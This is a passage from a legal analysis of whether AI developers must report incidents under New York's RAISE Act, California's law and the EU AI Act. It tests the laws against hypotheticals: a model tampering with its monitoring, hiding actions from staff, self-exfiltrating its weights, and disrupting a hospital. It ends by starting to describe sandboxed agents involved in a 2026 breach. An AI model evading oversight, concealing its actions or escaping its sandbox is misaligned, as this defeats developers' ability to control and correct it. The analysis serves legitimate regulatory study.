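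Reasonable belief depends on the facts the developer knows, regardless of what its managers have concluded. The act does not specify whose knowledge counts, and an engineer may understand an incident days before the legal department hears of it. The belief must also cover every part of the definition. In Cases B and C, this includes a materially increased catastrophic risk, so a company that disputes the risk can also dispute that the reporting period has begun.

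The reasonable-belief trigger makes New York's duty slightly broader as well as faster, because it covers probable incidents. In Case D, doctors might need weeks to establish whether the disruption injured the patient. During that time, a developer could argue under California's law that it had not yet discovered an incident, but New York would require a report once the known facts supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The developer could file an amended report later.

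### Models with a connection to New York

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if a company develops or deploys it in New York, or if it operates there, at least in part. The 2025 bill had the same limit. California's SB 53 has no such express limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

The RAISE Act's limit to New York hardly matters once a company offers a model nationwide, because some customers will be in New York. Before release, the act applies only if the company developed or operated the model at least partly in the state. A few researchers in a Manhattan office who help train the model would probably be enough. An employee using an in-house model from a Brooklyn apartment might be enough too, though the company could dispute that the model was "operating" in the state if its servers were elsewhere. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it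 only in San Francisco, New York's law would not apply before release, while California's could.

The enacted text of the RAISE Act uses "developed" and "operating" as alternatives to "deployed". It therefore does not support DWT's 2026 summary, which describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. That reading would exclude nearly every unreleased model.

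The RAISE Act does not address whether a company must report an incident that occurred before the model entered New York. For example, a serious deception might occur during training in Texas, three months before the company releases the model nationwide. If the 72-hour reporting period ended before the law applied to the model, the company could argue that it never had a duty to report. That argument would be much weaker if the company learned of the deception only after release.

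In Case D, the hospital's location could also matter. A model that disrupted a hospital in Buffalo was arguably operating partly in New York, even if the test took place in another state.

### Could new rules widen the duty?

The amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it make rules, a power California's law does not broadly give its own agency. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It has opened registration for large frontier developers ahead of January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

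DIGIT can adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This clearly covers procedure, such as the format of a report, and probably also lets DIGIT interpret vague terms. A rule could explain what "loss of control" means or how much training a model needs before it counts as a frontier model. It could also give examples of deception that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such rules could settle Cases B and C without changing the statute.

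They could not make Case A a critical safety incident, because an agency cannot remove the injury condition the legislature wrote into the law.

The act also allows DIGIT to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples include information after a critical safety incident and the submission of safety frameworks, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. DIGIT could therefore argue that it may create a separate duty to report near misses or thefts of model weights, without classifying them as critical safety incidents. A large developer that ignored such a rule might be fined, since the act penalizes failure to transmit documents required under it.

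A company would have good grounds to challenge that rule. "Consider" is a weaker word than "adopt", and the examples mostly concern follow-up information and documents that developers already have to prepare. The legislature also repealed a duty to report dangerous thefts in the same act that created DIGIT's power. A rule requiring more detail after a reportable incident would be fairly safe. A general duty to report near misses would be much easier to challenge, although DIGIT could make a serious argument that the broad wording allows it.

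Another statute would be a more secure way to widen the duty. DIGIT can recommend changes to the act in the annual reports it must produce from 2028. Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright have already introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, a bill described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would require companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. Depending on how the bill defines such an increase, it could cover the biological weapons finding in Case E, which the original RAISE Act probably would not have covered.

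## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act?

A developer whose model weights are stolen may well have to report the theft to the European Union, even if nobody gets hurt. None of the three American states requires this. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident covers only events that lead to harm. The duty to report such a theft comes from the European Commission's interpretation of the act, and a company could challenge that interpretation in court. The duty also applies only if the act covers the model, which is uncertain before release.

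### A duty for models and a definition for systems

Article 55(1)(c) of the act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. Providers must send the report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay".

Article 3(49) defines the key term. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", in the wording quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), that directly or indirectly leads to harm. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, lists the four kinds of harm that count:

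- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty therefore falls on companies that make models, while the definition of a serious incident concerns systems. According to Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system, but the file of weights behind it is not.

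The mismatch makes little difference once a model is connected to software that passes its output to other machines. A model needs such software to send an email or attack a server, and the two together look very much like an AI system, even in a test. The mismatch matters more when someone steals a copy of a model's weights. The copied file is not running, so a company could argue that no AI system has malfunctioned or had an incident.

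The definition better fits Article 73, which sets a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on that duty that explains what makes an incident serious. But the guidance applies only to Article 73, not to Article 55(1)(c), as the law firm Freshfields noted in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Model developers can therefore use it only as an analogy.

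### Whether property includes data

A model that escapes its developer's control is more likely to damage files and computer services than buildings. The act does not define "property", so it is unclear whether wiping a company's database or taking a cloud service offline for a day could count as serious harm to property.

The wiped database is a stronger case than the outage because its owner has permanently lost something valuable, much as if a fire had destroyed paper records. An outage may cost more money, but when it ends the owner still has everything it had before. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft Article 73 guidance considers how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent, and both factors could count strongly in the case of a wiped database.

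There is a good argument against counting either. EU legislators have named data separately when they wanted to protect it. The 2024 Product Liability Directive lists destroyed or corrupted data separately from damaged property. Article 3(49) doesn't mention data, so a court might conclude that legislators left it out on purpose. But that would be an odd omission from a law about software, since damage to data is the most common kind of damage that software does.

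Copying a model's weights is even harder to describe as harm to property, because the owner keeps the original and loses a secret and perhaps a commercial lead. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in a way that lists breaches of intellectual property rights separately from harm to property. The European Commission (2025) reproduced that definition in its draft Article 73 guidance.

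The fundamental-rights category may be easier to use if the data are personal. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a model that exposed thousands of patient records might lead to a reportable infringement even if it deleted nothing.

### How the Commission extended the definition

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address both models and stolen weights. For providers of general-purpose AI models, the Commission reads "AI system" in the definition to mean a model. Any incident or malfunctioning of a model therefore counts if it leads to one of the four kinds of harm.

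The Commission also considers that the duty covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", even if no one is hurt. These include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters, in which an intruder or the model itself copies them out.

The Commission reasons that breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55: to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. This makes practical sense, because a regulator can hardly judge how well a company protects its weights if the company does not have to report a theft. The argument is weaker as a reading of the text, because the legislature put the cybersecurity duty and the incident duty in separate points of the same paragraph, and neither point requires a company to report breaches.

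The guidelines do not explain when a breach is "serious". The act is also not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) noted. It is also unclear whether "cyberattacks" means attacks on the model, attacks by the model, or both. The link to the cybersecurity duty suggests attacks on the model, while the link to systemic risk also fits attacks by the model. The term probably covers both, because in a self-exfiltration the model is the attacker.

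### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The act does not set a number of days for reporting, but Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does. Independent experts led the drafting of the code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and its deadline for an initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
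|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. This is probably because a cyberattack can spread while the authorities wait for the report, whereas it may take time to connect a death with a model.

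Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. Suppose a power grid suffers permanent damage on March 1, and on March 10 an AI developer finds in its logs that its model had been inside the grid's control system. The initial report is due by March 12. The developer can't wait for proof that the model caused the damage, because reasonable suspicion is enough.

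The model's involvement can lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", which could cover a long chain of events. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred in the form it did without the malfunction. The Commission also includes secondary effects. By that test, a model that corrupts a hospital's appointment list indirectly leads to harm if a patient misses urgent treatment as a result.

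The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer, from secure storage by the model or "an unauthorised actor". This covers thefts in which the model does nothing, though "involvement" is an awkward word for them. It also seems to cover an intruder who opens the files without copying them.

The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which requires both repairing the damage and taking measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, the company sends a final report that also includes an analysis of the root cause.

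Signatories must look for incidents as well as report them. The Code lists police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers as places to check, but these will rarely help before release, when most of the evidence is in the company's own logs. Samwald and colleagues warn that such evidence may be scattered or overwritten before anyone notices a problem, so companies have to keep records in advance.

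### The reporting template

The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said it wanted consistent and transparent reporting, as summarized in MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

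*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a review by the law firm act legal, lists nine items of information and criticizes the lack of a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. For internal events, a more important omission is that none of the nine items covers whether the company had released the model or was using it in-house. California requires developers to disclose this.

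The items required in a report also suit an injury better than a theft. A company whose weights were copied would have to describe the "resulting harm" and the victim, even though it might be the only one to have lost anything so far. It can leave gaps in the initial report as long as it records what is missing. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is unsure whether that principle will hold in practice. Companies submit the reports through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

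### What each document can require

| Document | Legal weight | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55(1)(c) | Binding | The duty to report and the four kinds of harm |
| Commission guidelines of July 2025 | Not binding, but the basis for the Commission's enforcement | Cybersecurity breaches without further harm |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Voluntary, but a recognized way to show compliance | Deadlines, updates and contents of reports |
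| Reporting template | A tool for showing compliance | A form based on Commitment 9 |
| Draft Article 73 guidance | Concerns high-risk systems only | Analogies for causation and harm to property |

The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively. A company that ignored the guidelines and was fined could therefore still win in court, though few companies would want to test this over a stolen model.

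Most of the leading Western developers have accepted Commitment 9, with Meta the main exception. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each missing signature matters because the Code's chairs expected the rules for systemic risk to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

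A company that hasn't signed the Code must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but the Code's deadlines do not apply to it. It must show the AI Office how its own measures satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and it may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code and may take this into account when it sets a fine, but following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

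### The literal and the purposive reading

EU lawyers interpret a provision by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of a different commitment in the Code, uses all three methods and also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect.

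On a literal reading, a developer has to report only if an incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of the four harms. The Code gives this reading some support. Under its glossary, the act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, and the act defines "serious incident". The Code's stated purpose is to help providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones" or "extending existing ones", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

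A signatory could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms. *Effet utile* does not rule out this reading, because the deadline would still have a use. If a breach seriously damaged property, for example, the company would have five days to report it instead of 15.

The purposive reading starts from what the duty is for. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The legislature was evidently thinking of incidents involving models, so the Commission has good support for replacing "system" with "model". The recital is less helpful on breaches, because it still refers to a "serious incident" and deals with cybersecurity in a separate sentence.

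Companies that signed the Code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would find it harder to reject the Commission's view than companies that didn't, such as Meta. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks, and in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the act. That would make it hard for them to argue that a theft of weights is outside the AI Office's remit.

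The possibility of a fine favors the literal reading. A company could object that the Commission was fining it for not reporting an event that the act does not list. The Commission could answer that it had published its view more than a year before it could fine anyone. A court would probably accept the replacement of "system" with "model", but is less likely to accept the extension to harmless breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that the act covered the Hugging Face breach but may not cover future incidents.

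Neither reading makes near misses reportable in general, because a near miss has not led to harm. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the act included incidents that "might have led" to harm, but the final definition does not. The Code also treats near misses as separate from serious incidents.

Under the Code, near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework. The final report on a serious incident must also include any related patterns found in post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses. But that monitoring begins only when the model is on the market, so this rule would not require the report to include a near miss in training. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Office also "expects proactive reporting" beyond serious incidents. A company might mention a near miss for that reason, but the expectation is not a legal duty.

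The extension to breaches covers one important kind of near miss, in which someone has stolen a model's weights but not yet used them. The Commission expects a report of the theft while there is still time to prevent harm.

### The five cases under EU law

The table assumes that the AI Act applies to the model.

| Case | Literal reading | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A: weights of an unfinished model copied, nobody hurt | Probably not reportable | Reportable, within 5 days under the Code |
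| B: model in training tampers with its monitoring | Not reportable | Uncertain |
| C: model in internal use hides its actions from staff | Not reportable | Probably not reportable, unless it hid a breach |
| D: model under test disrupts a hospital, patient injured | Reportable if the injury is serious | Probably reportable even if the injury is minor |
| E: test finds major help with biological weapons | Not reportable | Not reportable |

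The two readings differ most clearly in Case A. Under the literal reading, the company would have to report the theft only if a stolen copy amounted to serious harm to property, which is doubtful. Under the guidelines and the Code, the theft itself is reportable. The company might argue that the breach was not serious because a weak early version of the model was worth little. A signatory to the Code would find that hard to argue, because the Code lists exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious breach and makes no exception for unfinished models.

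In Case B, nobody outside the company has been harmed, so the tampering is a serious incident only if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models, which suggests that a model can attack its own developer. If the model used a stolen password to shut down its monitor, that looks like a breach. If it changed a setting it had permission to change, that is probably not a breach, though the company still has a problem with the model's behavior. Unlike in California, the company would not have to decide whether the model deceived anyone or whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

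The state laws may cover more than the Code does in Case C. The Code defines deception to include evading oversight, but deception does not itself trigger a report under Commitment 9. A model that hides a skipped software test has not caused any of the listed harms or broken into any system. If the model hid that it had copied its weights to another server, the company would have to report the copying, not the concealment.

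Unlike California's law, EU law doesn't require the developer to have lost control of the model, so in Case D the developer gains nothing by arguing that the model followed its testers' instructions. But EU law requires serious harm to the patient's health, while California counts any bodily injury. On the Commission's reading, this difference may not matter, because a model that broke into the hospital's network has probably caused a serious cybersecurity breach whatever happened to the patient. The developer would then have to report within five days. The two-day deadline would apply only if the disruption was irreversible, which it probably wasn't if the hospital got its computers working again the next day.

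Case E is not an incident on either reading, because no harm or breach followed the test. It also isn't a near miss, since no serious incident was about to happen. The company would instead have to address the finding in its systemic risk assessment.

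## Does the EU AI Act apply to a model that has not been released?

The EU's reporting duty covers an incident only if the AI Act applies to the model involved. The act clearly applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market. It is unclear whether the act applies earlier, and therefore whether a company must tell the AI Office about a theft or a dangerous malfunction during training.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers a model before release is strongest for a model that its developer plans to sell in the EU, and weakest for a research model that is never released. The hardest question is whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house to build the products it sells.

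### Provisions on both sides

EU legislators first wrote the *EU AI Act* (2024) for AI systems with a specific purpose. They added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as LawAI explains, and this is partly why the provisions on scope fit together poorly. The table lists the parts of the act that matter most for unreleased models.

| Provision | Content | Effect before release |
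|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Applies the act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, and to providers that place general-purpose models on that market | Suggests that coverage of models begins with market placement |
| Article 2(6) | Excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | Exempts pure research models |
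| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before market placement or putting into service, except testing in real-world conditions | Exempts much of the work before release |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement out of the definition of a general-purpose model | Exempts the models themselves |
| Recital 97 | Treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service | Could cover in-house use |
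| Article 52(1) | Requires notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold | Applies during training or even before it |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from a model's "development" | Suggests duties before release |

Articles 2(8) and 3(63) have different effects, although they look like duplicates. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) lists the first among the act's exclusions and adds in a footnote that "for some reason" the act also excludes pre-market models explicitly. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activities. Stealing a model's weights is none of these, so if Article 2(8) were the only obstacle, the developer in Case A might still have to report the theft. Article 3(63) excludes the model itself from the definition of a general-purpose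 AI model, so the reporting duty does not apply to it.

The exception in Article 3(63) may cover only models used solely for research, development and prototyping. Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, limits the exception to models used for that "sole purpose", but the article itself omits the word "sole". If the limit applies, a developer would lose the exception as soon as its staff used the model for ordinary work, such as drafting contracts. Otherwise, the developer could claim the exception for any model still partly in development.

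Recital 97 also exempts a company that uses its own model in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), combines the two sentences into a single test that a model with systemic risk cannot pass. Since only providers of such models have to report serious incidents, this exemption should never release a company from that duty. A company could still argue that "always" does not apply to its model if the model already falls outside the definition in Article 3(63).

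### The market-only reading

On the simplest reading, a developer has no duties under the act until it places the model on the EU market. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of "provider" also supports this reading. A provider of a model is someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A company that has only developed a model is not yet a provider, and Article 55 binds only providers.

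The act's origins in product-safety law also suggest that it does not cover unreleased models. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that product-safety law applies to finished products. Nobody expects a carmaker, for example, to report every failed brake test to a market regulator. But the paper also points out that the AI Act protects fundamental rights, which product-safety law does not usually do, so the analogy is limited.

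Article 52(1) is the hardest provision to reconcile with the market-only reading. It requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission expects companies to estimate the computing power before a large training run starts, because they have to reserve it in advance. A company that plans a big enough run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists, which would make no sense if the act began to apply at launch.

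According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission has named other duties that relate to development, such as documenting how a model was trained and tested. These duties are easier to reconcile with the market-only reading than the notification duty, whose deadline can fall before launch. A company may only have to keep good records during training so that it can produce them at launch.

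The market-only reading would also leave companies' best models uncovered until they are released. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites an early 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that the most capable internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.

### Apollo Research's argument for covering in-house use

A different reading moves the starting point from public release to first use inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, set it out in December 2025. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes the argument, and Matteo Pistillo revised it in May 2026 as a chapter of a legal commentary. It has five steps:

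1. The act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service. Under Article 3(11), this includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union", so nobody outside the company needs to have access.
2. The definition of an AI system makes no distinction between customers and employees. A system's intended purpose is whatever its provider intends, which can be in-house work. A company that gives its Paris staff an unreleased coding agent has therefore put a system into service.
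3. Putting into service is not a trigger for general-purpose models. But a model can do little in-house work without added software, and with that software it is part of an AI system.
4. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. The duties for models then apply, although no customer has ever used it.
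5. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development only before that point. It therefore doesn't conflict with the first four steps. The exclusion ends when the company starts to use the system, inside or outside its own walls.

The last step is why earlier research and testing arguably stay outside the act. Recital 25 supports this reading. Product-oriented research is exempt before a system enters service, but the developer must comply with the act when it puts the resulting system into service.

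It is less clear how much of a model's training the exclusion covers. An earlier version of Apollo Research's summary placed both pretraining and later training outside the act. The current version gives only experimentation and planning as examples and does not specify what else is excluded. The change is sensible because training and use often overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying that it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. By Apollo's argument, the act might have applied to the model before its training ended, as soon as employees in the EU used a snapshot for real work.

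Pistillo also argues that the act would be inconsistent if it covered in-house systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. A company would then have duties for a system built on a narrow, fairly harmless model but none for one built on its most powerful model. He acknowledges, however, that the legislature may have deliberately imposed lighter duties on models than on systems.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that in-house use itself counts as placing a model on the market. Article 3(10) covers supply for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and an EU regulation on deforestation uses similar wording to cover a trader's use of goods in its own business. But he concedes that this reading would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Two other parts of Article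 2(1) apply the act to people in the EU who use AI systems, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. They matter less here because they concern systems, while the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models.

### When research is "scientific"

Even on Apollo's argument, Article 2(6) permanently exempts in-house models that a company developed specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else. Recital 25 contrasts such research with product-oriented research, but the act defines neither term.

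Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific research and product-oriented research from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance per year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve a production process, and it can take place in a full-scale factory. Pistillo draws two tests from this distinction, the scale of the research and its purpose.

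Some AI research passes both tests. Researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave to study the fault, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Others build models to find out how neural networks work inside. A project to use computer chips more efficiently in training, by contrast, would be product-oriented.

Neither scale nor purpose is a reliable test. Scale cannot be decisive, because the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator 27 kilometers around, is plainly a scientific instrument. Purpose can change, because a company may use a method from basic research in its next commercial model. Pistillo leaves open how much weight EU law should give to either test.

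### Where the argument is vulnerable

Apollo's argument depends on use "in the Union", and Pistillo acknowledges that this phrase is unclear. If a company in San Francisco restricted an unreleased model to its American staff, it could argue that it had not put anything into service in the EU. Many leading developers could restrict access this way to avoid the duty.

The fourth step, which treats in-house use as market placement, rests on Recital 97. Under EU case law that Pistillo cites, a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot override it. He uses that principle to reject a broad research exemption in another recital. A company could use the same principle against Recital 97, arguing that Article 3 defines market placement as "supply" and that a company doesn't ordinarily supply things to itself. But Article 3(11) also uses "supply" for a provider's own use, which weakens this argument.

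Article 3(63) causes more trouble, especially for the in-house use that worries safety researchers most. A model that designs experiments and writes training code for its successor is "used for research, development or prototyping activities", and the article excepts such models before they are placed on the market. Apollo would answer that the exception no longer applies because Recital 97 treats the model as already on the market, but this assumes that the model is general-purpose. The company would answer that Recital 97 applies only to general-purpose models and that Article 3(63) excludes this one from that category, but this assumes that the model is not yet on the market.

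A court could avoid this circularity by reading the exception to cover work done on a model but not work done by the model. That reading would fit the exception's reference to prototyping, and it would keep the exception from expanding as companies use AI for more of their research. It is probably the better reading, but the text doesn't require it.

Pistillo still calls the whole question open, as does the wider project his chapter belongs to. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, said in the institute's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions have "more than one reasonable interpretation".

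### The middle position and the model's lifecycle

According to LawAI, some legal authors take a position between these two. They hold that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that the rules can't be enforced until it is launched.

Suppose a company starts training a model in January and plans to sell it in Europe in November. In April, somebody steals the unfinished weights. Under the middle position, the company must report the theft in April. If it doesn't, the AI Office cannot punish it yet, because a company is not a provider until it places a model on the market. After the November launch, the AI Office can fine the company for not reporting the theft.

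This reading explains most of the text. It gives Article 52(1) a purpose, accounts for the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b), and keeps market placement as the event that makes a company answerable. It is harder to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes pre-market development and doesn't mention that the Act could apply to that development once the model is on the market. Supporters could reply that Articles 52 and 55 are specific rules for powerful models and should prevail over a general exclusion.

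The middle position also depends on the company's plans. In April, a developer may not know whether it will release the model, or may claim not to know. If it cancels the launch, the AI Office can't review what happened earlier. If it does release the model and reports the theft in November because it is worried about a fine, the report will do little to stop someone who stole the weights in April.

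The European Commission's guidelines come close to the middle position in their view of a model's lifecycle, though they do not expressly adopt it. The lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, which excludes smaller experimental runs before it. It includes everything the provider does to the model afterward, both before and after placing it on the market. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks for "each model throughout its entire lifecycle". The guidelines limit some other duties, such as technical documentation, to models placed on the market.

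The Commission's instructions for the months after August 2025 also fit the middle position. Companies that were training or planning a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market" were told to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission gave no similar instruction to companies that did not plan to market their model. The guidelines quote the exception in Article 3(63) but do not explain how it fits with duties that start in pretraining.

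In the Commission's view, further development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). If a company sells a model in Europe and fine-tunes an unreleased version for hacking tests, that version counts as the same model and is already on the market, so the company could not use the pre-release exemption in Article 3(63). Only a fresh pretraining run would clearly produce a new, unreleased model.

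The computing threshold leaves a small gap in coverage at the start of training. Under the guidelines, a model has systemic risk from the moment it meets the legal condition, which for most models means passing 10^25 operations. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations passes that mark when it is one-thirtieth complete, but doesn't pass California's threshold until it is one-third complete.

Companies that signed the Code of Practice have a weaker case that the Act doesn't apply before release. The Code's preamble refers to risk measures during development, before a model is on the market, and signatories promise to continue *developing* a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The AI Office also encourages "close informal cooperation" during training. A signatory that keeps to these commitments will already be in touch with the AI Office when something goes wrong, though informal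 contact is not the same as a duty to report.

### Three unreleased models

The table applies the four views to three models, all above the EU's computing threshold.

| Model | Market-only reading | Middle position | Apollo's argument | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later released in the EU | Covered from launch | Covered from the start of development, enforceable from launch | Covered from first in-house use in the EU | Lifecycle duties from pretraining |
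| Used only in-house to build products sold in the EU | Not covered | Not covered unless the in-house use counts as market placement | Covered if used in the EU | Covered if essential to the products |
| Research model, never released | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if the research is purely scientific | Probably not covered |

**A model later released in the EU.** The middle position is the most convincing here, mainly because of Article 52(1). The company has probably already told the Commission that the model is coming, and it would be strange if it did not then have to report the theft of the weights. The developer in Case A should therefore treat the theft as reportable while the model is still in training. Apollo's argument alone would put the theft in the exempt research phase unless employees in the EU were already using the model, although Pistillo treats a covered model's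 duties before public release as a separate question.

The market-only reading is also less convincing if the company discovers the theft late. Suppose the theft happens in April and the company finds out in December, a month after launch. By then the company is a provider, the stolen weights are an early version of a model on sale, and the Code's reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. It would be hard to argue that the company need not report the theft because it happened before launch.

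In Case D, a test disrupts a real hospital, and the developer might rely on the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8). The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data and check that a system complies. A test that accidentally affects a hospital doesn't fit that definition well. The AI Office could argue that the exclusion assumes contained tests, and that a company loses its protection when containment fails. That is a reasonable view of the exclusion's purpose, but the definition gives it little support.

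A model that a company uses only in-house to build products can still count as placed on the market under the European Commission's guidelines. It counts if that use is essential to something the company supplies to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that checks every customer's request for signs of misuse is probably essential to the service. A coding assistant that saves engineers an hour a day probably isn't, but that could change once it writes most of the product's code. The guidelines set no threshold for when a model becomes essential.

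The example also doesn't specify whether the work must take place in Europe. It mentions the Union only in connection with people's rights, whereas the Commission's other eight examples of market placement all mention the Union market. Read literally, it could cover a model that runs entirely in California, as long as the model is essential to a product for sale in Europe. That would close the gap that Apollo's argument leaves for companies with only American staff, but it requires a very broad reading of "on the Union market", and the guidelines provide for case-by-case assessment.

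Even if the act covers the model in Case C, the developer has little to report, because hiding actions from staff is not in itself a serious incident, though theft of the model's weights would be. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach doesn't settle how far the reporting duty extends to models like the one in Case C, because the breach also involved a model that OpenAI released that month.

**A research model that is never released.** A model built only to study how neural networks work falls under the research exemption in Article 2(6) on every reading. Most such models would also be far too small to have systemic risk. For example, OpenAI trained one with an architecture similar to GPT-2's, a 2019 model, and forced most of its weights to zero so that researchers could follow its computations.

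The act is hardest to apply to a model that is as large as a commercial one but that the company calls a research model and uses to improve the training of its products. By Apollo's argument, that research is product-oriented, so the exemption for science does not apply and the act covers the model if staff in the EU use it. The company would instead rely on Article 3(63), which makes an exception for models used for research "before they are placed on the market". Because this model will never be placed on the market, the company could argue that it is always exempt. The AI Office could argue that the exception covers only models a company intends to sell. If the company won, it could use its most capable model for years without a duty to tell the EU if the model's weights were stolen.

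## Was OpenAI legally required to report the July 2026 Hugging Face breach?

California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, though evidence published in August makes this less certain than state officials have suggested. New York's law was not yet in force. The strongest case for a duty to report is under the EU AI Act, but it depends on the European Commission's view that a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if the breach caused none of the harms listed in the act. The case also depends on timing, because OpenAI released one of the two models involved two days before the break-in.

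### How the breach happened

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each model powered many separate agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI confined the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The agents could install software only through an internal service called Artifactory.

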